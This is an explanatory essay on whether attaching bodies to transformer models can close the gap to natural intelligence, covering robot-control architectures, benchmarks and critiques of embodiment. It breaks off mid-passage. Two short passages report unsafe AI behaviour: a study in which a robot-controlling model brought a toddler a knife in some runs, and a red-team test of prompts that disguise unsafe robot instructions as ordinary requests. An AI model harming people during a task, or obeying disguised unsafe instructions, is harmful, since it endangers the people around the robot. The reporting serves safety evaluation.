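# Can Adding a Body to Today's AI Close the Gap to Natural Intelligence, or Must the Architecture Be Rebuilt?

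## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Most of today's advanced AI systems are transformers, neural networks that produce text, and increasingly other things, by predicting one small piece of output at a time from everything that came before it. Companies train them on large collections of text, images and video, and some now also use recordings of robots. Animals gain their abilities differently. A young rat, for example, learns about its surroundings by moving and feeling what the movement changed. Natural intelligence (the perceiving, acting, learning and understanding that animals, including humans, have) still differs from what transformers do, and researchers disagree about how to close the gap.

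In *The Sensation Modulating Network*, Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) ask whether adding embodiment to a "channel-first system" can close the gap to natural intelligence, or whether engineers must rebuild on "opponent-substrate principles". A channel-first system learns from the words people send one another, without having a body. An opponent substrate is a body whose elements pull against each other, as the flexor and extensor muscles do at the elbow. Nagarjuna and Karnam say they do not settle the question, but they are not neutral, since the network in their title is a design for an opponent substrate.

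According to the additive view, existing transformers will close the gap to natural intelligence once engineers give them sensors, actuators (motors and other moving parts) and robot data. People who hold the rebuilding view think a different architecture is necessary, with a different structure, learning rule or physical substrate. Some would change the goal a system learns towards or the wiring of its network, so the dispute covers more than muscles.

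Nagarjuna, who writes on Substack as gnowgi, explains his doubts about adding a body in *Snapshots and Streams*. He uses "snapshot" for everything a situation means to an agent at one moment, and "stream" for the word-by-word form in which people pass meaning on. A person's snapshot comes from the body's interaction with the world and changes constantly, while a language model assembles its snapshot from other people's streams and then stores it. He calls this a lens for describing today's systems and denies that it sets a limit on them. A grounded machine, he writes, would need many senses that feed one state, a body that acts in a world that responds, and an energy budget that gives the machine a stake in its own survival. An engineer who favors adding a body could accept everything on that list as a part to add. The disagreement is over whether those parts would work as intended on a network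 whose content already came from text.

Researchers discussed this topic at a conference in Okinawa, Japan, from 9 to 13 November 2026, under the theme "From Embodied AI to LLMs and Back". The programme, OIST's *ECogS 2026* (2026), lists an opening keynote on embodiment and large language models by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and a talk by Nagarjuna on the second day. Besides the choice between adding a body and rebuilding the architecture, the theme covered whether language models count as agents and what embodied approaches could offer AI alignment.

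### How a transformer works

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It handles images similarly, cutting them into small squares and treating each square as a token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into each position, and the network then transforms each position separately.

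Attention works by matching. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query there with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and the sum runs over all positions *m* up to *i*. Position *i* then receives the sum of the values, each weighted by its share. In the sentence "Maria dropped the kettle because it was hot", a well-trained network can give "kettle" a large share when it updates "it". The network learns to do this in training rather than from hand-written rules.

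After its last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program has the true next token and scores the network by −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. A p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Backpropagation then works out how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error, and the training program shifts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Companies repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. The main objective does not refer to a world or a body. The network learns facts about kettles so far as they help it predict text about kettles. The additive side argues that prediction this good forces the network to model kettles, while rebuilders reply that it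 has modelled what people write about them.

The adjustable numbers are called weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the temporary values (vectors, queries, shares and so on) that the network computes for each input and later discards. A transformer can therefore change its behaviour without changing its weights. If a user gives it the English meanings of four invented words and then uses those words, the model will respond accordingly. This is called in-context learning, and it undermines the simplest argument for rebuilding, that a transformer is frozen while an animal is not. Nagarjuna and Karnam accept that activations update in use and that updating alone therefore cannot distinguish a transformer from an animal. They propose a narrower test, that whatever reconfigures in use must itself be a body of opposed elements.

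### Bodies and symbols before transformers

Early AI researchers built robots that sensed, thought and acted in turn. The standard example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. A program turned its camera images into logical statements about the room, a planner searched for steps that would make a goal statement true, and the motors carried out the steps. Shakey could do this, but slowly and in rooms that its builders had furnished with plain blocks.

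Around 1990 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in essays such as "Elephants Don't Play Chess" that the central model was the problem, and that a robot could sense the world directly instead of keeping a description of it up to date. His robots had layers of simple controllers, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Genghis, a six-legged robot from his laboratory, walked over rough ground without a map. Brooks expected intelligence to develop from such beginnings. His method gave robots good reflexes, but nobody has extended it to language or long-range planning, which is a reason for caution about proposals to start again from the body.

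The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a different objection to symbolic AI in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, as opposed to the people who read its output. He proposed connecting a base of elementary symbols to categories that the system can recognise with its senses, and building the rest by combination. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes". Since only the base has to be connected to the senses directly, an engineer might in principle add that connection late, by giving senses to a system that already has the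 words.

### What counts as embodiment

In its weakest sense, embodiment means only that a model is connected to a machine. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee gave the company's GPT-6 Astra model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the painting was astonishingly good after five iterations. The model had learned everything it knew about bridges and paint before it was connected to the arm.

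Sensorimotor embodiment requires a loop in which the system's actions change what it senses next, and it acts again on the result. Body-anchored cognition requires that the content of thought come from the agent's own action and take its own body as the point of reference, so that a cup is something within reach of the left hand before it is an object at certain coordinates. Nagarjuna and Karnam derive a testable difference from this, which is that two robots with standard mapping software will produce the same floor plan of the same room, whereas two body-anchored agents with different anatomies should form different models of it.

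A system with internal embodiment senses its own bodily states, such as energy or fatigue, and must regulate them. Keeping these states within the range the system needs to keep working is called homeostasis. The strongest form of internal embodiment is the living body, which has to keep rebuilding itself and dies if it stops. Nagarjuna and Karnam contrast the living body with a servo, a motor that drives a joint to a position someone else has chosen and loses nothing of its own if it misses that position.

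Every computer is a physical thing, so one might ask whether every computer already has a body. Materialists typically insist that minds need some physical realisation. University of Minnesota's *Can minds be disembodied?* (2026), which announces a talk that the philosopher Hong Yu Wong is due to give on 10 December 2026, asks whether physical realisation entails embodiment. If it did, a transformer on a rack of chips would have a body, and having a body would no longer distinguish a rat from a transformer.

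### Four parts of the gap

"The gap" conflates at least four things: physical skill, the data and energy needed for learning, adaptation during use, and grounded meaning. Progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

Physical skill is the easiest to measure, and AI's physical skill is far behind its mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified all 17 million lines with several checkers by the next day. That July, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had tested ten robot-control models on 18 real handling tasks, with ten trials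 of each. The best model succeeded in 12.8% of its trials. It stacked bowls six times out of ten and never managed to insert a charger or cap a pen. Human experts who steered the robots by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms could do the work and the failures came from the control models.

In the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests more easily than they acquire a one-year-old's perception and mobility, which is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed this to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find the older skills easy because they have evolved to do them so well. In a newer version from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, language models solve olympiad mathematics at gold-medal level but can't write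 down the answer with a pencil. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) made the same point about humanoid robots, which can do backflips but struggle with stairs or a glass of water.

The gap that the paradox describes is changing, and Chen and colleagues froze their results before GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August, then to 43% by November. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot-control design. Playground sells evaluations, and it acknowledges that robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks unsolved. Even so, the ranking favours the additive view on this part of the gap, because the leaders are ordinary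 transformers that were not built for robots. It remains doubtful how widely their skill applies. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a task-by-task review done in February for the research institute Epoch AI, found delivery and warehouse robots in commercial use but most other handling still in the laboratory. It identified transfer to new objects and places as the main bottleneck.

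How much data and energy a system needs to learn is a separate question from how well it performs, since a robot could fold laundry perfectly after training that used far more of both than any animal could. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and a single data-centre processor can draw 700. The data comparison is less fair than it looks, because an animal inherits a nervous system shaped by evolution, and a defender of transformers can say that their training has to stand in for evolution as well as childhood.

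Adaptation during use is how a system changes after its training ends. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model steers a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Everything the model gains from practice is stored in a file and would be lost if the file were deleted, whereas a rat that learns a maze changes its brain.

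There is no agreed test for grounded meaning, the problem Harnad raised. The nearest evidence concerns whether models that handle a situation well in words also handle it well in a physical scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as text and then through the controls of a simulated robot. In text the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot they often misread their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these are not everyday rates. Perhaps the word "knife" never meant a knife to the model, or perhaps the model knew what a knife is but failed to see that it was holding one. Better vision would fix only the second problem.

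### The ladder from adding to rebuilding

The proposals for rebuilding differ in how much of today's system they would discard, and that gives them an order.

| Rung | What changes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Added body | Engineers attach sensors and actuators and train on robot data | The transformer and the way it learns |
| 2. Training signal | The system learns from how the world changes, especially through its own actions, and relies less on the human record | The network and the rule that adjusts its weights |
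| 3. Learning rule | Weights change by another procedure, for example during use and from signals local to each connection | Much of the wiring |
| 4. Network structure | The wiring follows animal nervous systems | Ordinary computers and ordinary robots |
| 5. Internal states | The system has variables such as energy that it must keep in range, and these drive what it does | The robot's materials |
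| 6. Physical body | The body's materials and mechanics do part of the sensing and computing | Possibly nothing |

The additive view goes no further than adding a body, while Nagarjuna and Karnam's position is on the top rung. The order is rough, and a builder can skip rungs. For example, putting a soft, elastic hand on a transformer-driven arm changes the body but not the network. A system can also gain a feature in name without moving up a rung. An engineer could feed a battery reading to a transformer as one more token, which would give the system an internal state in a trivial sense, but nothing in its learning would depend on keeping the battery full.

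Commercial robotics already occupies the lower rungs. The vision-language-action models that Rivière and Denain describe, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, add a body and change little else. 1X derives movements from a model that first learned to generate video, and SkildAI trains in simulation across many robot shapes, so both come closer to changing the training signal. Rivière and Denain point out that all these firms are betting that broad training beforehand beats starting from scratch on each task.

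A rebuilder therefore has to say which rung is necessary for which part of the gap. Someone could consistently hold that adding a body will be enough for physical skill, that learning with only the resources an animal has needs a new learning rule, and that grounded meaning needs a body whose survival is at stake.

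## Adding a body to a transformer

Most companies that build robot-control models start from a transformer that already handles text and images, and some explicitly describe the body as something to add to a mind. NVIDIA's 2025 paper on its humanoid model GR00T N1 opens with "General-purpose robots need a versatile body and an intelligent mind", as though engineers could make the two separately and join them. Physical Intelligence wants one model that can run any robot on any task, much as one language model answers questions on any subject. Google DeepMind builds its robot models on Gemini, its general-purpose model, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls the result "the intelligence layer" for adaptable robots. Parada writes that most robots follow narrow programmed routines or are steered remotely, and cannot learn for themselves or cope with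 unpredictable surroundings.

The case for this approach is that much of a household job depends on recognition and judgement rather than movement. A robot told to clear a table has to recognise a plate, tell leftovers from food that someone is still eating, and put the plate in the sink but not the phone beside it. Nobody could record robots handling every such case, but a model trained on the internet's text and pictures has already been trained on examples of most of them. Robot recordings are then needed only to train movement, and recordings from one robot can help train others. If this is right, robots that start from a pretrained model should outperform robots trained from scratch, by the widest margin on objects and rooms missing from the robot recordings.

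### From images and an instruction to a movement

Researchers usually start with a vision-language model, a transformer that takes pictures and text and answers in text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built Physical Intelligence's model π0 on PaliGemma, an open model from Google with about three billion weights. The robot has up to three cameras. Software shrinks each picture to 224 × 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens per picture and 768 for three cameras. An instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" adds a few more tokens, and the robot's current joint angles add one. Attention links the word "cup" to the squares that show the cup, which the model learned to do before anyone connected it to a robot.

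The original model lacks only a suitable output, because it produces words and a robot needs numbers, such as target joint angles, many times a second. Engineers collect training examples through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the person's commands. The network then learns by imitation to produce those commands from the images, the joint angles and the instruction. Engineers have two main ways of representing the commands.

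### Movements as words

Google's RT-2 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) kept the network's architecture and wrote robot movements as text. Each step specified the change in the hand's position along three directions, its rotation about three axes, how far the gripper should open, and whether the task was over. RT-2 divided the range of each movement quantity into 256 equal bins and gave each bin its own token. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a movement of 1 centimetre to the right falls into bin 154. The model outputs the token for 154 as it would output a word, and software converts it back into a distance. The training loss is also the one language models use, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token.

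The team ran about 6,000 trials on a one-armed mobile robot. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data, against 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which did not start from a vision-language model. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, RT-2 picked a rock. The additive argument predicts such results, but the researchers also reported that the robot gained no new movements from the web. It could reach for and grasp far more things, but only in ways that people had already demonstrated.

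Bins work poorly when robots need fast, fine movement. Two arms with seven numbers each, controlled 50 times a second, require 700 tokens per second of motion. If each token took 10 milliseconds to compute, the robot would need seven seconds of computing for each second of motion. RT-2's largest version ran at only one to three steps a second, with a single arm. Fast control also makes learning harder. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *FAST* that at high rates each movement is nearly identical to the one before, so a network can score well by repeating its last output and learn little about the task. They compressed each sequence before turning it into tokens, using the same transform that JPEG uses to shrink photographs, which leaves fewer tokens that each carry more information.

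### Movements out of noise

In the other method, the network produces a short sequence of movements at once, which roboticists call an action chunk, without using tokens for movement. The network starts from random numbers and changes them step by step into a sensible movement, using a procedure called flow matching.

Let A be a chunk that a human operator recorded, ε a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers, and τ a number between 0 and 1. Training blends the two:

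A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The straight line from noise to movement has the same direction, A − ε, at every point. The network v receives the blend, the value of τ and the observation o (the pictures, the instruction and the joint angles), and training teaches it to output that direction by minimising

L = E ‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

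where E stands for the average over recorded chunks, random draws and values of τ. When the robot is working there is no recorded A to copy. The program draws fresh noise, asks the network for the direction, moves a small step δ along it, and repeats until τ reaches 1:

A_(τ+δ) = A_τ + δ · v(A_τ, τ, o)

Take one joint at one moment, and suppose the operator moved the elbow to 0.80 radians and the random draw is −0.40. The direction is 0.80 − (−0.40) = 1.20. At τ = 0.25 the blend is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × (−0.40) = −0.10, and the network should output 1.20 given that value. In use, the network takes ten steps of δ = 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.12, so the elbow's value goes from −0.40 to 0.80. A real network's output varies from step to step, because many recorded movements could fit the same noisy input and the network outputs their average direction.

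Random starting points let flow matching choose between different movements instead of averaging them. Suppose a vase stands between the robot and a cup, and half of the operators reached round it to the left and half to the right. A network trained to output the single movement with the smallest squared error would output the average and hit the vase. With flow matching, some random draws lead to the left-hand movement and others to the right-hand one. Bins also avoid this problem, because the network can give probability to both sides, but flow matching doesn't need to produce hundreds of tokens in a row.

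In π0, by Black and colleagues, a robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers for each time step. A chunk has 50 time steps and covers one second, so it holds 700 numbers. The program uses ten denoising steps, as in the elbow example. On a high-end consumer graphics card, the whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds, of which the ten steps take 27. The steps are quick because the large network processes the pictures and the instruction once. Only a second, smaller set of about 300 million weights, called the action expert, runs ten times, and it reads the large network's stored results through attention. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 uses the same method with 16 time steps in a chunk and four denoising steps.

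π0 controls its fast robots at 50 time steps a second, but it carries out 25 steps of a chunk before computing a new one from fresh pictures. The network therefore does not react to anything for half a second at a time. Meanwhile, simple motor controllers hold the arm to its planned path, even if the cup tips over.

### Slow reasoning and fast control

Large models that reason in words can take a second or more to answer, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass, so builders divide the work. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which an "embodied reasoning" model makes a plan and passes it to a vision-language-action model that issues the low-level commands. Google DeepMind's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives video of the room, picks the next step, checks whether it worked and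 corrects any failure. Parada reports tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

Much of the reasoning model's job is to judge when a step has finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. On such tests the model reached 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is good enough for moving on to the next chore but not for pouring, where a second can overfill the cup, so the fast model still has to control the pouring.

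Other companies put the division inside the robot-control model. In GR00T N1, the vision-language part runs ten times a second and the movement part issues motor commands 120 times a second. Helix, which the humanoid robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, has a larger gap between the two rates. A network of seven billion weights processes the scene seven to nine times a second and sends a vector of numbers to a network of 80 million weights, which controls the upper body 200 times a second. The small network has its own camera input, so it can correct a grasp without waiting for the large one. Because the vector is learned, it can carry information that a written plan would leave out.

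Attaching a controller to a pretrained model can damage the model. Training on robot recordings adjusts the weights only to reduce error on movements, so the model can lose abilities it already had, such as telling a rock from a sponge. A typical symptom is that the robot ignores the instruction and does what it did most often in training. RT-2 counters this by co-training, which keeps ordinary questions about web pictures in the training mix alongside the robot data.

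Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a more specific cause. An action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are nearly meaningless, but backpropagation still uses them to change the pretrained weights. The team stopped backpropagation from the expert into the large network, so the expert can read from that network but cannot change it. The large network learns from web data and from the same robot movements compressed into tokens, so it still picks up what matters for moving. Robots trained this way followed instructions better and learned faster than robots trained without the block.

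The need for such a barrier is a problem for the additive view, but does not refute it. What the pretrained model has learned about spoons and what the expert learns by moving them do not improve each other automatically, so engineers have to control how each affects the other. In an animal, the two kinds of knowledge develop together from birth. Still, the barrier works and requires only a few changes to the training procedure.

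### Unfamiliar homes and a car factory

Physical Intelligence tested the central prediction in April 2025 with its model π0.5. The company recorded about 400 hours of two-armed robots on wheels in roughly a hundred places and combined the recordings with data from other robots and from the web. It then tested the robots in homes outside the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket. Results in new homes improved with the number of places in the training data. With about a hundred places, they came close to those of a model trained in the test rooms themselves. Results fell when the researchers left out either the data from other robots or the web data. Some failures had physical causes, such as unfamiliar drawer handles or an arm hiding the spill it was meant to wipe. The test covered only tidying and did not compare the robots' speed with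 a person's.

On a real humanoid, NVIDIA's pretrained GR00T N1 model succeeded in 76.8% of trials, compared with 46.4% for a network trained from scratch on only that robot's demonstrations. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the success rates were 42.6% and 10.2%, so the pretrained model's relative advantage was larger when data was scarce. The two networks also differed in size and design, so pretraining may not account for the whole margin.

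Physical Intelligence published a cleaner comparison in December 2025, between two models that differed only in whether they had earlier robot training. The company gave both models less than nine hours of extra data per task and tested them on tasks that a roboticist had proposed as a kind of Olympic games for household robots, including turning a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. The model with earlier training on many robots succeeded about half the time. The other, which started from a vision-language model, completed none of the tasks. Knowledge from text and pictures was therefore not enough for these jobs. This result is compatible with the additive view, which always called for robot data, but general knowledge of the world contributes less than the argument about clearing a table suggests.

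A model can also score highly with only a narrow skill. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models that had scored up to 95% on a popular set of simulated tasks. After modest changes, such as moving the camera or starting the arm in a different position, success rates fell below 30%. Many models barely reacted to changes in the instruction's wording, and some ignored the instruction altogether. The models had learned a particular scene from a particular view. The study took place in simulation, and newer models are better, but the poor results of Chen and colleagues' real-robot test in July 2026 suggest that the weakness had not disappeared by then.

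The strongest industrial result so far is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes laboratory tests on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate must be relative, because a rise of 100 percentage points would mean going from never succeeding to always succeeding. A 100% gain could therefore be a rise from 10% to 20%, which would leave the robot useless for that task, or from 45% to 90%.

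The company also tried the model in two working Mercedes-Benz plants, at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into the matching containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) explains that the reasoning model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time in what the companies call a proof of concept.

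The 96% figure is hard to interpret because, as 凤凰网 notes, the company did not disclose the number of trials, the time each task took or the pace of the line. With 50 trials, 48 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 87% to 99%, while a thousand trials would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one success. If it refers to single brackets, a container that needs ten of them would be fully correct only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). A factory would also want to know how long the robot ran between human interventions.

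The model had extra training for the job. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training markedly improved performance and that little performance was lost in the move to the real line. This supports one part of the additive view, that a general model can quickly become a competent specialist. The trial did not test whether the same robot could walk to the next station and do a different job without more training.

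A robot that runs on a language model inherits that model's weaknesses. Along with Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind published a test of several hundred prompts that disguise unsafe instructions to a robot as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that the company also uses to produce simulated training data for its robots, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Both figures are for models that reason, and 凤凰网 points out that they do not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5 itself.

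### Skills that move between bodies

If the rebuilding view is right that thinking is closely tied to the body, a skill learned in one body should be of limited use in another. The additive view implies that skills should transfer well, and there is good evidence that they do, at least between similar robots.

Padalkar and colleagues built the first large collection of data for such tests, Open X-Embodiment, with contributions from many laboratories. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, a critical review by Hoffmann and Patni (2025), puts it at 60 datasets from 22 types of robot, most of them arms. Padalkar and colleagues trained a version of RT-2 on several of these datasets and tested it on Google's own robot, using skills that appeared only in recordings of a smaller arm. RT-2 succeeded in 27% of trials when trained without the other laboratories' data and 76% when trained with it. When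 the researchers removed only the smaller arm's recordings, success fell to 43%, so most of the gain came from another robot's data. Both robots were single arms with two-fingered grippers, however, so the experiment tested transfer only between similar bodies.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on Google DeepMind's previous generation of robotics models, introduced a training method called motion transfer, which let a humanoid perform tasks demonstrated only on a two-armed tabletop robot. That generation also included a model that "thinks before taking action" (Google DeepMind, 2025) by writing out its reasoning between movements. In July 2026 Parada reported that the smallest Gemini Robotics 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and number of joints are very different. Gemini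 Robotics 2 also controlled an ordinary two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). It used the hand to tie knots and seal a plastic bag.

Parada's announcement gives no success rates for the newly adapted robots, and she concedes that their walking speed, precision and dexterity still need work. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots "still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks". A child who needed 200 demonstrations to learn each new tool would seem slow, but 200 examples is few for robot training, which means the model already had most of what it needed for a new body.

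### The charge of weak embodiment

Hoffmann and Patni discount this kind of transfer. They think the models that learn from many robots work because the designers took the robots' bodies out of the problem. RT-X, the model from the Open X-Embodiment project, outputs seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening three to ten times a second, sorted into bins like RT-2's. It does not represent the arm's joints or the forces between the gripper and the object. Any arm that can put its gripper at given coordinates will do, so the model can treat 22 kinds of robot as nearly one. Hoffmann and Patni call such systems "weakly embodied".

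In the strong sense of embodiment, the body does part of the work of sensing and control. A well-built pair of mechanical legs can walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer, because the swing of the legs does what a controller would otherwise have to do. Sense organs can simplify a task in the same way. When a fly moves forward, things beside it cross its view faster than things ahead. The facets of a house fly's eye are packed more densely towards the front, which compensates for this, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit can serve the whole eye. Robots that run on transformers mostly use standard cameras and plain grippers. Their builders could not easily use an eye like a fly's, because the vision part of the model learned from ordinary photographs.

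Hoffmann and Patni argue from this that the new robots share faults with the symbolic AI of Shakey's time. Knowledge from text lets a robot describe riding a bicycle but gives it little grounding for staying upright on one, which is a milder form of Harnad's problem. The intelligence is in one large central model, and sensing, deciding and acting form a single, slow loop through it. Moravec's cart, an early Stanford robot, paused to compute between movements, and Hoffmann and Patni consider the new robots' three to ten decisions a second still too few for real work. They acknowledge that transformers are far more flexible than handwritten rules because they learn their representations from data, and that vision-language models help keep the robot's picture of the world up to date.

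Hoffmann and Patni's argument about learning is more fundamental, because faster computers would not answer it. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness except for sessions in a round arena. One kitten walked, and its movement pulled a second kitten around in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could place their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at an approaching object. Hoffmann and Patni compare a robot that learns from teleoperation to the kitten in the carriage. They grant that the robot's recordings contain the operator's commands, whereas the passive kitten never had access to the other's. Even so, the robot cannot try its own actions and see what happens.

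Hoffmann and Patni also expect that the more kinds of body a shared model has to represent in detail, the less each robot can gain from the others. Designers can hide the differences behind gripper coordinates or use one type of robot for everything, but neither removes this trade-off. Hoffmann and Patni would rather see robots learn actively in one body, with fast low-level controllers that work like a spinal cord, and with the body and the controller designed together.

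The best reply to Hoffmann and Patni is that they reviewed systems from 2022 to 2024, and several of their complaints no longer fit. π0 outputs joint positions, Helix corrects movements 200 times a second using its own camera input, and GR00T N1 has a slow and a fast network that work on two time scales. At least one robot now has a hand with 22 degrees of freedom instead of a plain gripper. The trade-off between learning from many robots and fitting one body has also turned out milder than they feared. Adding other robots' data helped in the tests of π0.5 and RT-X, and the adaptation with fewer than 200 examples suggests that a model can learn a good deal that is common to many bodies and learn the particular body late. Some companies now let robots improve from their own attempts, which would let them learn from their own movement, as the kitten in the carriage could not.

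Other criticisms still apply. π0's movements are finer than RT-X's, but it takes in new images only twice a second, which is slower than the rate Hoffmann and Patni objected to. Most of these models learn mainly from camera images. Touch is hard to add because, as Hoffmann and Patni write, there is "no touch on the Internet", and readings from one robot hand do not match those from another. Builders also generally do not design the body to make control easier.

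Whether any of this limits what the robots can do depends on the task. The test by Chen and colleagues fits the criticism in one respect, because the best model failed the charger and pen cap tasks, which require feeling contact and adjusting to it. But human operators did both tasks with the same robot arms, so an engineer who favors adding a body to existing models can conclude that better control software will be enough. Hoffmann and Patni could answer that each operator had a lifetime of handling things with their own body, while the robot's software had no such history.

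## Changing what the system learns from: world models and trial and error

A robot's software could gain something like an operator's experience of handling things if it learned more from what happens when a body acts and less from text and recorded commands. Two Turing Award winners who criticize language models want this change. Yann LeCun thinks systems should learn to predict how the world will change and use those predictions to choose their actions. Richard Sutton thinks they should learn from the rewards their own actions bring. Both call today's language models the wrong core for an intelligent machine, but neither proposes copying the brain's wiring or building artificial muscles.

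LeCun left Meta to pursue his idea. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, launched in Paris in January 2026 to build world models for drones, robotaxis and other autonomous machines, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. At a summit in July, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

In his talks, LeCun often compares the data a child receives with the data used to train language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. The largest language models are trained on around the same amount of text. The comparison overstates the value of visual data, because one moment of a child's view is nearly identical to the next, while text condenses what millions of people have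 found out. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, since a learner can only learn to predict what has some regularity.

### Predicting in an abstract space

Some world models predict by generating pictures. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, is a transformer that can turn a single image into a minute of video along a chosen camera path. LeCun objects to using such models for planning. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and a model that has to produce every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene rather than its pixels.

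While still at Meta, LeCun worked on the best-known system of this kind. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video without any text. The training program cuts each clip into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder converts the visible blocks into vectors. A predictor then takes those vectors, together with markers for the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs a vector for each hidden block. A second encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the correct vectors. The loss is the difference between the two sets:

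L = ‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, Δ holds the position markers, E and Ē are the two encoders and P is the predictor. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, so if the predictor outputs (0.2, −0.5) and the target is (0.3, −0.1), the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Because the encoder is also learning, it can leave the positions of the leaves out of its vectors and keep the position of the trunk.

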